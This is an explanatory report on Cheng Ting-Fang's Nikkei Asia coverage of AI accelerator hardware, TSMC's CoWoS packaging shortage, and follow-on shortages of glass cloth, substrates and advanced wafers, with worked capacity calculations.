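# Cheng Ting-Fang's reporting on AI servers and the CoWoS packaging shortage

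## Who Cheng Ting-Fang is and how an AI server is made

Cheng Ting-Fang is the chief tech correspondent of Nikkei Asia, the English-language publication of the Japanese media group Nikkei. She works mainly from Taipei. Terrapinn's conference biography, *Ting-Fang Cheng* (2026), says she covers the global chip industry and its suppliers, with close attention to China's chip ambitions and US-China tension. Since 2023 she and her colleagues have also covered the hardware behind artificial intelligence. Much of that hardware uses chips designed by Nvidia, the American company behind the leading AI chips, and made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Other firms, mostly Taiwanese, then build the chips into servers.

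Cheng writes many of her stories with Lauly Li, a tech correspondent at Nikkei Asia since March 2018, according to the Hinrich Foundation's *Lauly Li*. The two shared the 2022 Hinrich Foundation Award for Distinguished Reporting on Trade, which the US National Press Foundation runs. *Nikkei Asia captures international business reporting prize*, by the publication's executive editor, Peel, lists the three winning articles. In one, Cheng and Li traced the parts of an iPhone 13 to explain why electronics companies were struggling to get components. In another, after interviewing more than two dozen senior executives, they argued that no Western country could bring the whole chip supply chain home. In the third, published less than 36 hours after Russia invaded Ukraine, they and Kim Jaewon in South Korea warned that chipmakers could run short of industrial gases such as neon. Like their reporting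 on AI chips, all three articles start from a familiar product or policy and work upstream to inputs that few readers have heard of.

Some of Cheng's evidence comes from executives speaking on the record. In *China’s surging chip tool imports from south-east Asia*, a newsletter of April 2026, she described visiting two suppliers' building sites within a few days. At one, Tien Wu, chief executive of the chip packaging and testing company ASE, told reporters that ASE was constructing six plants at once. At the other, Wallace Kou, who runs the memory-controller designer Silicon Motion, told her that the near-term risk of an AI bubble looked low. Both men's companies benefit from the AI boom, so their optimism is weaker evidence than ASE's spending, which Wu expected to exceed $7 billion that year. The newsletter also included figures from Cheng and Li's analysis of Chinese customs data, which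 anyone with the data can check.

Other stories rely on unnamed sources. In March 2026 Cheng and Li reported a shortage of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in PCs and servers. The summary in the Financial Times' *A CPU crunch and Alibaba’s latest chip* credits "multiple sources with direct knowledge of the matter" for the main finding, that waits had grown from one or two weeks to an average of eight to twelve. Readers can't tell whether such sources are buyers with a complaint or sellers who want to justify a price increase.

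In an early example of this kind of reporting, Nikkei Asia reported on 7 April 2022 that makers of chip production machines, including Applied Materials and ASML, had told chipmakers to expect waits of up to 18 months. According to Taiwan News, the average wait had been three to four months in 2019 and ten to twelve in 2021. Unnamed sources attributed the delays to the toolmakers' own shortages of lenses, valves, pumps, engineering plastics and electronic modules. The same sources said TSMC feared for the schedules of its new factories and that its buyers were flying abroad to press suppliers for earlier delivery. A named source, the chairman of the Taiwanese company Unimicron, put the wait for some equipment in his own line of business at up to 30 months. Less than four weeks later, Fitch (2022) reported in The Wall Street Journal, in *Global Chip Shortage's Latest Worry*, that waits for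 chipmaking machines had lengthened, and such agreement between newsrooms is about the best check an outsider can get on anonymous sourcing.

### The processor and its memory

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for training and running AI models. Nvidia's data-center graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. The B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, is a useful example of how they are made because analysts removed one from a server and examined it. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) lists two very large GPU chips and eight stacks of memory in a single package.

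Nvidia designs the GPU chips and TSMC makes them. TSMC prints the circuits onto round silicon wafers, then cuts each wafer into individual chips, or dies. The number of wafers it can process in a month is its wafer capacity. A die can't be larger than the reticle, the area a lithography machine can expose at once. TSMC's *CoWoS* gives the area of 3.3 reticles as about 2,700 square millimeters, so one reticle is roughly 820. Each of the B200's GPU dies is nearly that large. A designer who wants a larger processor has to join several dies together, and so depends on a company that can join them.

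The memory comes from other companies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron compete to supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the eight stacks in the B200 that TechInsights examined came from SK Hynix. Each stack consists of memory chips joined by vertical copper connections that run through the silicon. According to Counterpoint Research, this design can deliver terabytes of data per second.

### Why ordinary packaging is too coarse

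HBM is fast because each stack sends data over many wires at once. The original design has 1,024 wires per stack and the newest version, HBM4, has 2,048, according to the study site *From Sand to Superintelligence*. The B200's stacks have 1,024 each, so eight of them need 8,192 data wires to the processor.

Suppose an engineer tried to run those wires across an ordinary circuit board. *Emulating a large memory with a collection of small ones* (2012) puts the minimum spacing of wires on a board at about 0.15 millimeters. Side by side in one layer, 8,192 of them would make a ribbon 1.2 meters wide. Even a board with wires four times as fine would need about 30 centimeters. On one version of TSMC's packaging the wires can sit 4 micrometers apart, and the same ribbon shrinks to 33 millimeters, about the length of one side of a large GPU die. (This is a rough sum. It leaves out the ground wires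 that engineers put between data wires, and real designs spread the wires over several layers.)

The same problem applies to the joints between parts. *HexaMesh* (2022) gives typical spacings for three kinds of joint. The last column below, calculated from those spacings, shows how many joints would fit on a square grid.

| Joint | What it connects | Spacing in micrometers | Joints per square millimeter |
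|---|---|---|---|
| Solder ball | Package to circuit board | 500–1,000 | 1–4 |
| C4 bump | Chip or interposer to substrate | 150–200 | 25–44 |
| Microbump | Chip to interposer | 30–60 | about 280–1,100 |

Conventional packaging can reach only the middle row of the table. It places the chips on a substrate, a small many-layered board whose wiring links them. This is far better than linking separate packages across a circuit board, but *PlaceIT* (2025) treats the substrate's links as a bandwidth bottleneck, which designers relieve by putting silicon under the chips. An interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring between the chips and the substrate, does this and makes the bottom row possible. The wires on a plain interposer work well only over 2 to 4 millimeters, so the memory has to sit right beside the processor.

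### How CoWoS works

TSMC calls its method chip on wafer on substrate, or CoWoS, after the order of assembly. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes the steps for the standard version.

TSMC begins with a blank silicon wafer, etches deep holes into it and fills them with copper to carry power and signals from top to bottom. It then builds several layers of copper wiring on the upper surface to connect the chips to one another, and finishes with tiny copper pillars capped with solder. This wafer, which will become many interposers, contains no transistors, but making it takes much of the same machinery as making chips, which helps explain why a chipmaker does the work. Specialist packaging firms such as ASE and Amkor have comparable methods but must get the silicon layer from a chip manufacturer.

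The next step is "chip on wafer". Machines take GPU dies and memory stacks that have passed testing and place them face down on the pillars. An oven melts the solder to fix them in place. Resin fills the gaps underneath and then encases the chips. TSMC turns the wafer over and grinds the back down to about 100 micrometers, until the copper-filled holes show through.

In the "on substrate" step, TSMC adds larger solder bumps to the wafer's exposed back, cuts the wafer into units and attaches each unit to its substrate. Each B200 unit already contains two finished GPU dies and eight finished memory stacks, so a fault at this stage can ruin many working chips.

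The B200 uses CoWoS-L, a newer variant that TSMC offers for larger packages. The standard type, CoWoS-S, has a one-piece silicon interposer and reaches its limit at 3.3 reticles. CoWoS-L instead embeds small silicon bridges in a molded base, which provides the densest wiring only where two chips meet. In January 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia would convert CoWoS-S capacity to CoWoS-L as Blackwell took over (Taipei Times, 2025). Because capacity for the two variants is not interchangeable, there can be a shortage of the one a chip needs even when total CoWoS capacity looks sufficient.

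TSMC has produced CoWoS packages in volume since 2012, before the AI boom began. According to TrendForce, the first version to join processors with HBM came in 2016, when Nvidia adopted it for its P100 GPU. CoWoS was a specialty product for years, but in 2023 orders exceeded TSMC's packaging capacity.

### From package to data center

The substrate comes from another small group of companies. The substrate connects the package's fine wiring to the coarser wiring on the server's circuit board, and woven glass fiber, called glass cloth, keeps it stiff. Ibiden of Japan makes substrates for AI chips and was selling all it could produce at the end of 2024, its chief executive said in an interview carried by the Taipei Times (2024). Unimicron and Kinsus, both Taiwanese, are also suppliers. Buyers who run short have few alternatives. Kinsus's chief executive gave Cheng and Li an interview in March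 2026, and according to the Financial Times' summary of it, Nvidia and TSMC had verified only three substrate makers for use with CoWoS.

Specialist firms then test the finished packages. Wang reported in *Nvidia's Taiwan inner circle powers up for the Blackwell era* that Huang singled out two Taiwanese companies for packaging and testing at the Computex trade fair in 2025, KYEC and ASE's subsidiary SPIL. The ASE site that Cheng visited in April 2026 was for a $3.4 billion testing plant. ASE broke ground there ten days after completing the land purchase.

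In the last step, contract manufacturers known as server makers build the machines for cloud companies and computer brands. They mount the accelerators on circuit boards and add CPUs, networking, power supplies and cooling. The product may be a single server with eight GPUs or a cabinet-sized rack in which 72 GPUs work together. NVIDIA names Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Pegatron and Inventec among its manufacturing partners for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, and says 25 factory sites in Taiwan contribute rack components. The finished racks go to data centers.

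Foxconn is building a computing center in Taiwan with 10,000 Blackwell-generation GPUs in about 139 racks of 72 GPUs each. Each GPU has two dies and eight stacks of HBM, so the center requires 20,000 of the largest dies TSMC can make, 80,000 HBM stacks, 10,000 CoWoS packages and 10,000 substrates.

### Why one short input sets the total

Every accelerator needs all of these parts, so a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. If there are enough wafers in a given month for 100 accelerators, enough memory for 90 and enough packaging capacity for 80, only 80 can be made. Packaging is then the bottleneck, the input whose shortage limits total output. Even if TSMC doubled its wafer output, the month would still end with 80 accelerators, plus more unpackaged dies.

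Now let TSMC raise packaging capacity by a quarter, to 100. Output rises only to 90, because memory has become the bottleneck. Whoever forecast that the new packaging lines would deliver 20 more accelerators was right about the lines and wrong about the accelerators. (Real production has some give. Companies hold stocks, and a designer can bring out a version with less memory. Over a few months, though, the simple rule is close enough.)

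The example also shows why it is hard to identify the bottleneck by interviewing suppliers. If customers want 120 accelerators, then wafers, memory and packaging all fall short of demand. Executives from all three businesses could truthfully tell Cheng that orders exceed what they can make, though only one of the businesses would be the bottleneck. Better evidence would be a stockpile of one part waiting for another, or a rise in total output soon after one supplier expands.

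The suppliers and analysts cited here agree that AI computing is in short supply, but differ over which input is scarcest and how long it will stay so. In July 2023 Patel and colleagues called CoWoS the primary limiting factor for AI accelerators. By 2026 their firm, SemiAnalysis, was pointing to a lack of factory capacity for advanced processors and memory. In June 2026 TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said the strain extended across power, chip capacity, equipment and upstream suppliers, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers*. A month later, Chen (2026) described both advanced wafers and CoWoS as still tight in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*. In October AMD and Nvidia were investing in substrates, packaging and testing, as Wang (2026) reported in *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity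 amid 4x expansion constraints*.

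## The view that packaging is the limit and new capacity will end the shortage

In September 2023, at the SEMICON Taiwan trade show, TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, told Nikkei Asia that AI chips themselves were not in short supply. "It is the shortage of our CoWoS capacity," he said. According to Shilov (2023), in *TSMC*, Liu said the company could meet about 80% of its customers' needs. He called the problem temporary and expected new capacity to ease it in a year and a half, which would have been about March 2025. Techzine's *TSMC* adds that he blamed a tripling of demand for CoWoS in a year, and lists Nvidia's A100 and H100 among the delayed processors.

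On those numbers, the gap looks easy to close. If TSMC could fill 80% of its orders, it needed only 25% more capacity to fill them all, and it was planning to double its CoWoS capacity in 2024. Doubling would let it supply 160% of what customers wanted in September 2023, so Liu's forecast would roughly hold as long as demand grew by less than 60% in the meantime.

### Why the forecast was reasonable

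TSMC had spare wafer capacity in 2023. In the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), held that July, the company forecast that its revenue would fall by about 10% that year and attributed part of the drop in its profit margin to lower factory utilization. AI processors accounted for only about 6% of revenue. C.C. Wei, then chief executive, told analysts that TSMC had no trouble supplying the chips and that the shortage was in packaging, "especially for the CoWoS". Because wafer capacity was idle, each added packaging line could increase accelerator output, provided there was enough memory.

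Packaging lines are also quicker to add than chip plants. Wei has said that a new chip plant takes two to three years to build, according to t.media. Even when packaging machines were scarce in July 2026, the wait for them was seven to nine months or more, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. The advantage is largest when TSMC already has a finished building for the machines. Shilov mentions a packaging plant costing nearly $2.9 billion that TSMC had just announced in 2023 and that was rumored to open in 2027, which would be no faster than building a chip plant.

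Finally, demand had risen suddenly, and such surges often fade. Liu told analysts in July 2023 that nobody could extrapolate the "short-term frenzy" over AI into the long term, and that TSMC couldn't predict whether demand would keep rising or flatten in 2024. If it had flattened, the planned expansion would have been more than enough.

### What happened to the date

The expected end of the shortage kept moving later. On the July 2023 call, Wei expected the tightness to ease "probably towards the end of next year", meaning late 2024. Seven weeks later, Liu's estimate of a year and a half moved that to early 2025. In July 2024 Wei, by then also chairman, said he hoped to balance supply and demand in 2025 or 2026, James reported in *TSMC CEO predicts chip shortages through 2025*.

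Wei said in the same remarks that TSMC had more than doubled its CoWoS capacity in a year and planned to double it again in 2025. Yet in October 2025 the company still described both chipmaking and advanced packaging as very tight, according to VectorShift's summary of TSMC's earnings call.

The shortage had not eased by July 2026. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that "now it limits my customers' growth". Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, put "extremely tight" in quotation marks, but those words don't appear in the official transcript, and Wei's actual words were arguably stronger. When an analyst asked whether supply would still be short at the end of 2027, Wei didn't say when supply would meet demand, only that he expected very strong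 demand until 2029 or 2030. Two months later, and three years after Liu's interview, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) still listed CoWoS among the capacities in short supply.

So Liu was right about what was short in 2023, and TSMC delivered the expansion he was counting on. His mistake was about demand.

### How much capacity there is

TSMC says how fast its CoWoS capacity is growing but does not publish how large it is. "I will not give you the exact number," Wei said in 2023. The figures in circulation come from the press. TrendForce's *Facing CoWoS Shortage, TSMC's Taichung Plant Joins Capacity Support* (2023) repeats a Commercial Times estimate for 2023. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Boosts CoWoS Production 20% to Meet Surging Demand* cites a report from the Taiwanese outlet UDN for 2024. Chen calls the 2027 figure market chatter.

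| Year | CoWoS wafers a month | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12,500–25,000 | Press estimate of 150,000–300,000 "units" a year, assuming units are wafers |
| 2024 | 35,000 | Press report of a target |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | Market talk about future output |

The first two rows fit TSMC's statement that capacity more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. The third row is less trustworthy, and would mean that capacity grows 5.7 times in three years.

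Estimates of the shortfall have hardly moved. Liu's 2023 figure of 80% left 20% of needs unmet. In September 2026 the news site Domino Theory cited reporting that put the gap between supply and demand at about 20% as of June. The second number is a press estimate and may measure something slightly different. If both are roughly right, demand multiplied several times over, growing about as fast as capacity.

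The shortage affects some chip companies more than others. An executive at C Sun, a Taiwanese maker of packaging equipment, told Domino Theory in April 2026 that Nvidia had secured more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, pushing Broadcom and AMD toward other packagers. C Sun sells machines to those packagers, so it is likely to know about the shift, but it also benefits from the claim. Chen's supply-chain sources likewise described Nvidia and Apple as dominating TSMC's advanced chipmaking and packaging.

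Poor yields do not explain the shortage. In May 2026 a TSMC vice president said that the company's newest CoWoS package, 5.5 reticles in area, had yields above 98%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (2026). Eliminating every remaining defect would add about 2% to output.

Equipment is a more serious constraint. TSMC's finance chief said in July 2026 that he expected no bottleneck in its expansion plans. On the October call, TSMC acknowledged that equipment supply was tight but said it had been working with toolmakers well in advance (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). In late October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reported an eight-month wait for equipment, so a machine ordered then would arrive around June 2027. It also cited a TrendForce report that TSMC might raise CoWoS prices by up to 20%, which TSMC has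 not confirmed.

### Why more capacity did not close the gap

According to t.media, Wei put growth in CoWoS demand at roughly 80% a year in 2026. Three years of growth at that rate would multiply demand by 5.8, almost exactly the growth in capacity that the press figures imply for 2024 to 2027. The match is partly luck, since the figures come from different sources, but it shows how a company could expand capacity nearly sixfold and still have the same percentage of orders unfilled.

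Some of the demand may not be real, because customers who fear a shortage have a reason to ask for more than they need. Wei said in July 2026 that he believed every customer was telling him the truth, but "you put all the truth together, it's not a truth". TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand and checks the progress of data centers, so that its chips don't end up in storage. Published gaps between supply and demand may overstate the shortage for the same reason.

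The packages have also grown, so each wafer yields fewer of them. A common rule of thumb for the number of packages of area S that fit on a round wafer of diameter d is

πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the package's. The second subtracts the packages lost at the rim, estimated by dividing the wafer's circumference by the package's diagonal. For a 300 mm wafer and a package area of 2,700 square millimeters, the 3.3-reticle limit of the older CoWoS-S, the formula gives 26.2 − 12.8, or about 13, which would leave half the wafer unused. That count is too low for pieces this large. A scale drawing with straight cuts and 3 mm left clear at the rim has room for 17 squares of that size, but only nine at 5.5 reticles, or about 4,500 square millimeters.

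A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *TSMC explores using 510x515 mm rectangular silicon wafers* cites Nikkei for counts of 29 H100s or H200s per wafer, but only 16 B200s. On those counts, a packaging line that switched from the H100 to the B200 would produce 45% fewer packages from the same number of wafers. If TSMC quadrupled its wafer capacity while its customers made that switch, it would ship only 2.2 times as many packages.

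But counting packages exaggerates the loss. Each B200 contains two large GPU dies and each H100 one, so a wafer that used to carry 29 dies now carries 32. Customers still get slightly more processing silicon from each wafer, but they can no longer assume that twice the CoWoS capacity means twice as many accelerators.

Wei said in October 2026 that TSMC was producing 5-reticle packages in volume and developing larger ones of 9 and 14 reticles, according to 张. Only two square 14-reticle packages would fit on a wafer.

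### Panels instead of wafers

Much of that waste comes from cutting squares out of a circle, and a rectangular panel avoids it. On 20 June 2024 Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC was exploring panels as a "radical new chip packaging approach". According to Tom's Hardware's summary, the panels under test measure 510 by 515 mm, about 3.7 times the area of a wafer, and the change would probably take five to ten years. Panels require new machines throughout the production line, including the robotic arms that carry them. TSMC told Nikkei only that it was following progress in advanced packaging, "including panel-level packaging".

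Cheng reported on TSMC's new packaging method in April 2025. Techmeme's *TSMC is close to finalizing specs for a new chip packaging method* confirms her byline and shows that she relied on unnamed sources. According to TrendForce, she reported that the first panel would measure about 300 by 300 mm, much smaller than the one in the 2024 report. She also reported that TSMC was building a pilot line in Taoyuan and might begin limited trial production as early as 2027.

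Other accounts give the smaller panel as 310 by 310 mm. Zhang (2025), in *TSMC's advanced technology*, reports that the supply chain expected this size, and TrendForce later reported, in research carried by I-Connect007, that TSMC has made it the standard. The difference hardly matters, because both sizes hold the same number of packages in all three rows below. Moving from the 510 by 515 mm panel to either size has a large effect. The counts assume square packages on a straight grid, with 3 mm left clear at every edge.

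| Package area | 300 mm wafer | 310 × 310 mm panel | 510 × 515 mm panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles | 17 | 25 | 81 |
| 5.5 reticles | 9 | 16 | 49 |
| 14 reticles | 2 | 4 | 16 |

For the smallest package, the large panel holds almost five times as many as a wafer, well above the 3.7 times that area alone would suggest. If the formula's 13 were used as the wafer count, the gain would look sixfold. The smaller panel TSMC has chosen to start with holds only about one and a half times as many as a wafer. For the 14-reticle package, it doubles the count, but only from two to four. Anyone who expected TSMC's first panel line to deliver the 3.7-fold gain in the 2024 report would overestimate the gain by a factor of about two, or two and a half for the smallest package.

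Wei was more guarded than Cheng's sources. Zhang reported that on 17 April 2025, by most accounts the same week as Cheng's story, Wei said panel-level packaging was still under study and TSMC had not decided whether to put a line in Taiwan or the United States. Later events have mostly supported Cheng. In June 2026, *Global suppliers race accelerates* (Chen, 2026) reported that toolmakers had installed the first demonstration machines for CoPoS, TSMC's panel version of CoWoS, at its subsidiary VisEra. In July, Wei told analysts that a cheaper alternative to CoWoS was about a year from maturity. He didn't name it, but in October he described CoPoS as a way to hold down future costs. A line maturing in mid-2027 would fit Cheng's report of trials that year.

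Volume production is further off, and outside forecasts differ. TrendForce's own research puts it in the second half of 2028. The Commercial Times, cited by TrendForce, gives 2028 to 2029 and says one of the main obstacles is warping, which worsens as the pieces get larger. DIGITIMES's *TGV still faces technical barriers; CoPoS commercialization not likely until 2030* (2026) gives the latest date.

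TSMC does not expect panels to replace wafers even then. Shilov (2026) reported in *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon* that the company thinks wafers will remain the better choice for the largest AI processors, with as many as 58 large dies in one package. Area can't be the reason, since the table shows panels gaining most on the biggest packages, so warping is more likely.

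Other companies may reach panel-level production first. *ASE Pushes Panel-Level Packaging Automated Line* (Zhong, 2026) reports that ASE plans to mass-produce on 310 by 310 mm panels in the first half of 2027. Nikkei reported in August 2026 that Powertech, another Taiwanese packager, would start panel-level production for AI chips as early as 2027, and TrendForce adds that Powertech intends to raise capacity from 1,000 panels a month to 5,000 in 2028. Even if all 5,000 were large panels, they would hold about as many 3.3-reticle packages as 24,000 wafers, which is an eighth of the CoWoS output that market talk attributes to TSMC for 2027.

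### Packaging by other companies and in other countries

In 2023 specialist packagers such as ASE and Amkor had good reasons to hold back. Analysts cited by Shilov pointed out that a packager loses one chip when it spoils an ordinary processor, but hundreds or even thousands of dollars when it spoils a package with four processor dies and eight memory stacks. Its profit on such work was too small to justify that risk.

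By 2026 ASE had changed its mind. It is spending about $10.5 billion this year, according to Domino Theory, up from the more than $7 billion its chief executive gave in April. Taiwan's five largest packaging and testing companies are spending a combined $14.4 billion. Domino Theory compares this with $6 billion to $12.8 billion at TSMC, but TSMC's range also covers testing, mask making and other items, so its spending on packaging alone is lower. C Sun's orders also suggest that outside packagers are expanding. These companies provided 8% to 10% of its revenue last year and will provide more than 20% this year. They can't simply copy TSMC's lines because TSMC doesn't share all of its methods, so each has to work out its own process.

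Intel's alternative design, the embedded multi-die interconnect bridge, or EMIB, puts small silicon bridges inside the substrate instead of using a large interposer. Analysts on the July 2026 call asked Wei twice whether the newest version, EMIB-T, threatened TSMC, and he said he welcomed it. TSMC earns most of its money from making chips, and a customer who can get chips packaged at Intel can buy more of them from TSMC. Wei didn't claim to know how well EMIB-T works, saying that the technology "looks good, according to the newspaper". He also appeared to say that the gap between supply and demand was wider in packaging than in chipmaking, which is the best recent evidence that packaging was still in shorter supply. In October he said he thought no company but TSMC was producing 5-reticle packages in volume.

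TSMC is also taking packaging abroad. In July 2026 it added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei said the new money would probably pay for at least four chipmaking and packaging plants, but gave no schedule. TSMC is building another 13 plants of both kinds in Taiwan over the next several years. Bruce Bateman, a chip analyst who spoke to Domino Theory, expects TSMC to finish two more plants in 2028, one in Taiwan and one in Arizona, and to need at least another year to reach good yields. Until new plants open, he said, TSMC has no more packaging capacity to offer.

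## The view that the shortage moves from one input to the next

New packaging plants will help only if TSMC can get everything else that goes into a package. In January 2026 Nikkei Asia published an exclusive about a shortage of one such input, the glass cloth that stiffens chip substrates. Cheng promoted the story as its reporter. Apple and Qualcomm, which need the cloth for phone chips, were competing for it with Nvidia, Google and Amazon, which need it for AI chips. In a passage that 9to5Mac quoted, Nikkei Asia said that the Japanese company Nitto Boseki (Nittobo) made the most advanced types almost alone.

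Apple sent staff to Japan and asked government officials to help it get a larger share of glass cloth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Glass cloth could be the next great AI shortage*. Nvidia and AMD sent people to Nittobo's headquarters. None of the three got extra supply. Qualcomm tried Unitika, another Japanese maker, whose output is far smaller than Nittobo's.

The story fits a view that competes with Mark Liu's. On this view, packaging was merely the first shortage anyone noticed. Each expansion uncovers another shortage behind it, so no single expansion frees the supply of AI chips. Bilal Hachemi, who follows substrates at the research firm Yole Group, told Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains* that copper foil, solder mask and copper-clad laminate could run short in the same way. (Laminate is the sheet of glass cloth,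 resin and copper from which manufacturers make boards and substrate cores.)

### Why large packages need special glass

Nittobo's T-glass expands by 2.8 parts per million for each degree it warms, according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Reportedly Plans 2028 Next-Gen T-Glass* (2026). Silicon expands at about the same rate, but the resin and copper in a substrate expand several times as fast. Cloth woven from T-glass limits their expansion.

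If the substrate still expands by 10 parts per million per degree more than the silicon above it, and the package cools by 200 degrees after soldering, the substrate shrinks by an extra 0.2% of its width. That is 57 micrometers for a single-reticle chip about 29 mm across, and 134 micrometers for a square 5.5-reticle package. The joints at each edge of the larger package would be out of line by half of that, or 67 micrometers, and the bumps are only 150 to 200 micrometers apart.

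The solder stops the layers from sliding, so the package bends instead. For a given curvature, the height of the bend grows with the square of the package's width, so for a square package it is proportional to the area. A 5.5-reticle package would bow 5.5 times as much as a single-reticle one with the same layers. Phone chips could therefore use ordinary glass for years, but AI accelerators can't. Nittobo plans to release a cloth in 2028 that expands by only 2.0 parts per million.

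Bigger packages also use more cloth. TrendForce's *Glass Fiber Cloth* (2026) notes that the substrate for Nvidia's Rubin GPU is larger than its predecessor's and has more layers.

### Nittobo's expansion

Nittobo has about 90% of the T-glass market. It began in textiles and first made glass fiber in 1938, according to its June 2026 annual securities report. To make T-glass, it melts silica-rich glass at 1,600 to 1,700°C, spins it into yarn and weaves the yarn into very thin cloth. Rivals have to master each step and then win customers' approval. Until they do, their new capacity won't count as real supply, according to DIGITIMES's *AI驅動高階玻纖布需求 帶動台日業者擴產與第二梯隊供應商布局* (2026).

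In August 2025, Japan's economy ministry approved a subsidy of up to ¥2.4 billion for one expansion, at a plant in Fukushima. The later dates below come from TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B* and Li's *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* (2026).

| Due | Planned change |
|---|---|
| July 2027 | Fukushima plant starts supplying cloth and roughly triples its capacity |
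| March 2028 | Capacity in Taiwan reaches twice its 2025 level |
| March 2029 | Total T-glass capacity reaches 3 times its level in the year to March 2026 |
| March 2030 | Total reaches 3.6 times that level |

Tripling in three years means growth of 44% a year. At C.C. Wei's figure of about 80% a year, CoWoS demand would grow to 5.8 times its starting level over the same period. If AI chips need cloth in proportion, Nittobo's expansion covers only about 40% of the increase in demand, unless AI companies take cloth from phone makers, which they might. If AI chips used half of the T-glass in the base year and all of it three years later, their supply would grow sixfold, just enough to meet that demand.

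Supply was still tight in late 2026. Evertiq's trade column of 23 November, *PCB, copper & laminate supply update* (2026), still called glass cloth the bottleneck and said prices were rising every month. Even ordinary circuit-board material was getting scarcer, because laminate makers were switching capacity to the advanced kinds. Five days earlier, the Global Electronics Association, an industry body, had issued an alert titled *Growing Shortages Across the PCB Supply Chain Threaten the Next Wave* (2026).

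The expected end of this shortage has also moved later, much as it did for CoWoS. In January Nikkei Asia reported that there would be no relief before 2027. In April Hachemi estimated that relief would come in the second half of 2027 at the earliest. By June the gap was likely to last through 2027, according to *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027* (Wang, 2026). In August Nittobo's president, Hisanobu Hayashi, said of the plan to triple capacity that "even this expansion will not be enough".

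Other companies offer some help. Nan Ya Plastics of Taiwan is to weave about 20% of Nittobo's cloth by 2027. According to a broker's note reported in October by 三立新聞網's *T-glass擴產追不上需求！「這大廠」明年EPS拚4.4元 法人喊目標價81元*, Taiwan Glass's version had passed customers' tests, though the note also recommended buying the company's shares. More weaving requires more looms, which may also be scarce. DIGITIMES's *市佔率超過9成 豐田織布機華麗轉身成AI擴產瓶頸？* (2026) asks in its headline whether Toyota's looms, which have over 90% of their market, have become a bottleneck for AI. If so, the shortages now extend from data centers back to weaving machines.

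### Substrates

The companies that buy this cloth through laminate makers are also expanding. Kinsus's chief executive, Scott Chen, told Li and Cheng in March 2026 that the company was starting its largest expansion yet and planned to build a factory every two to three years, according to the Financial Times's summary of the interview. Kinsus is expanding mainly to keep up with Nvidia and TSMC, and it also supplies AMD and Micron. Chen sets the pace based on how fast TSMC and other chipmakers build their own plants.

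That is a sensible way to avoid building too much, but it ensures that substrate capacity grows only after TSMC expands. A new Kinsus factory also needs glass. At the SEMICON Taiwan trade show in September 2026, Chien Shan-chieh, chairman of Kinsus's rival Unimicron, said that AI had worsened the substrate shortage. He added that the industry depends on tool and material suppliers, many of them small and medium-sized Japanese firms with their own capacity problems, the Taipei Times reported.

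Analysts have forecast a long substrate shortage before. In July 2021, Citigroup analysts expected substrate supply to grow by 16% a year through 2024 and demand by 18% to 19%, according to Fortune (2021). If supply and demand had started out equal, demand would have exceeded supply by only about 7% after three years, a gap that one bad year for chip sales could erase. Chip sales had a bad year in 2023, when even TSMC's revenue fell.

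### Wafers and memory

Liu's argument depended on TSMC's spare wafer capacity in 2023, which was gone by late 2025. Wei said capacity for TSMC's advanced processes was "about three times short" of what AI customers needed, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *TSMC Flags Severe Capacity Gap as AI Workloads Outpace Advanced-Node Supply* (2025). He was referring to the 7, 5 and 3 nm processes, whose names mark successive generations of chipmaking.

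The packaging expansion helps explain the change. By the earlier count, a CoWoS wafer of B200s carries 32 large GPU dies. The standard formula gives about 63 dies of that size on an ordinary wafer before any losses to defects, so each CoWoS wafer uses the dies from about half an ordinary wafer. If CoWoS output rises from 35,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 200,000 in 2027, and all of it goes to packages like the B200, TSMC will need roughly 84,000 additional advanced wafers a month. Those wafers have to come from new plants, which are slow to build, or be diverted from customers who make something other than AI chips.

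At TSMC's shareholder meeting in June 2026, Wei described shortages almost everywhere. "We are trying not to become the bottleneck," he said, according to Wang (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*. Chipmaking equipment was short, and the toolmakers blamed their own component suppliers, the same explanation that Nikkei Asia's sources had given in 2022. Wei expected supply to take years to meet demand, Techzine reported, citing Bloomberg. The headline of Morales (2026), *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*, makes much the same point. But Wei thought the supply chain would eventually find a balance, because companies "do not want to suffer the pain for a third consecutive year", so he did not hold the rival view in its strongest form.

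In September Chen reported that 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS capacity were all short, and that TSMC was reallocating its capacity and giving more 3 nm wafers to Annapurna, Amazon's chip unit. Cliff Hou, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, said the same month that the company was building 25 chip and packaging plants that year. It used to build five or six a year. In late November Hou told a nervous market that Taiwan's chip industry was still growing strongly, while DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026) described advanced capacity as still short.

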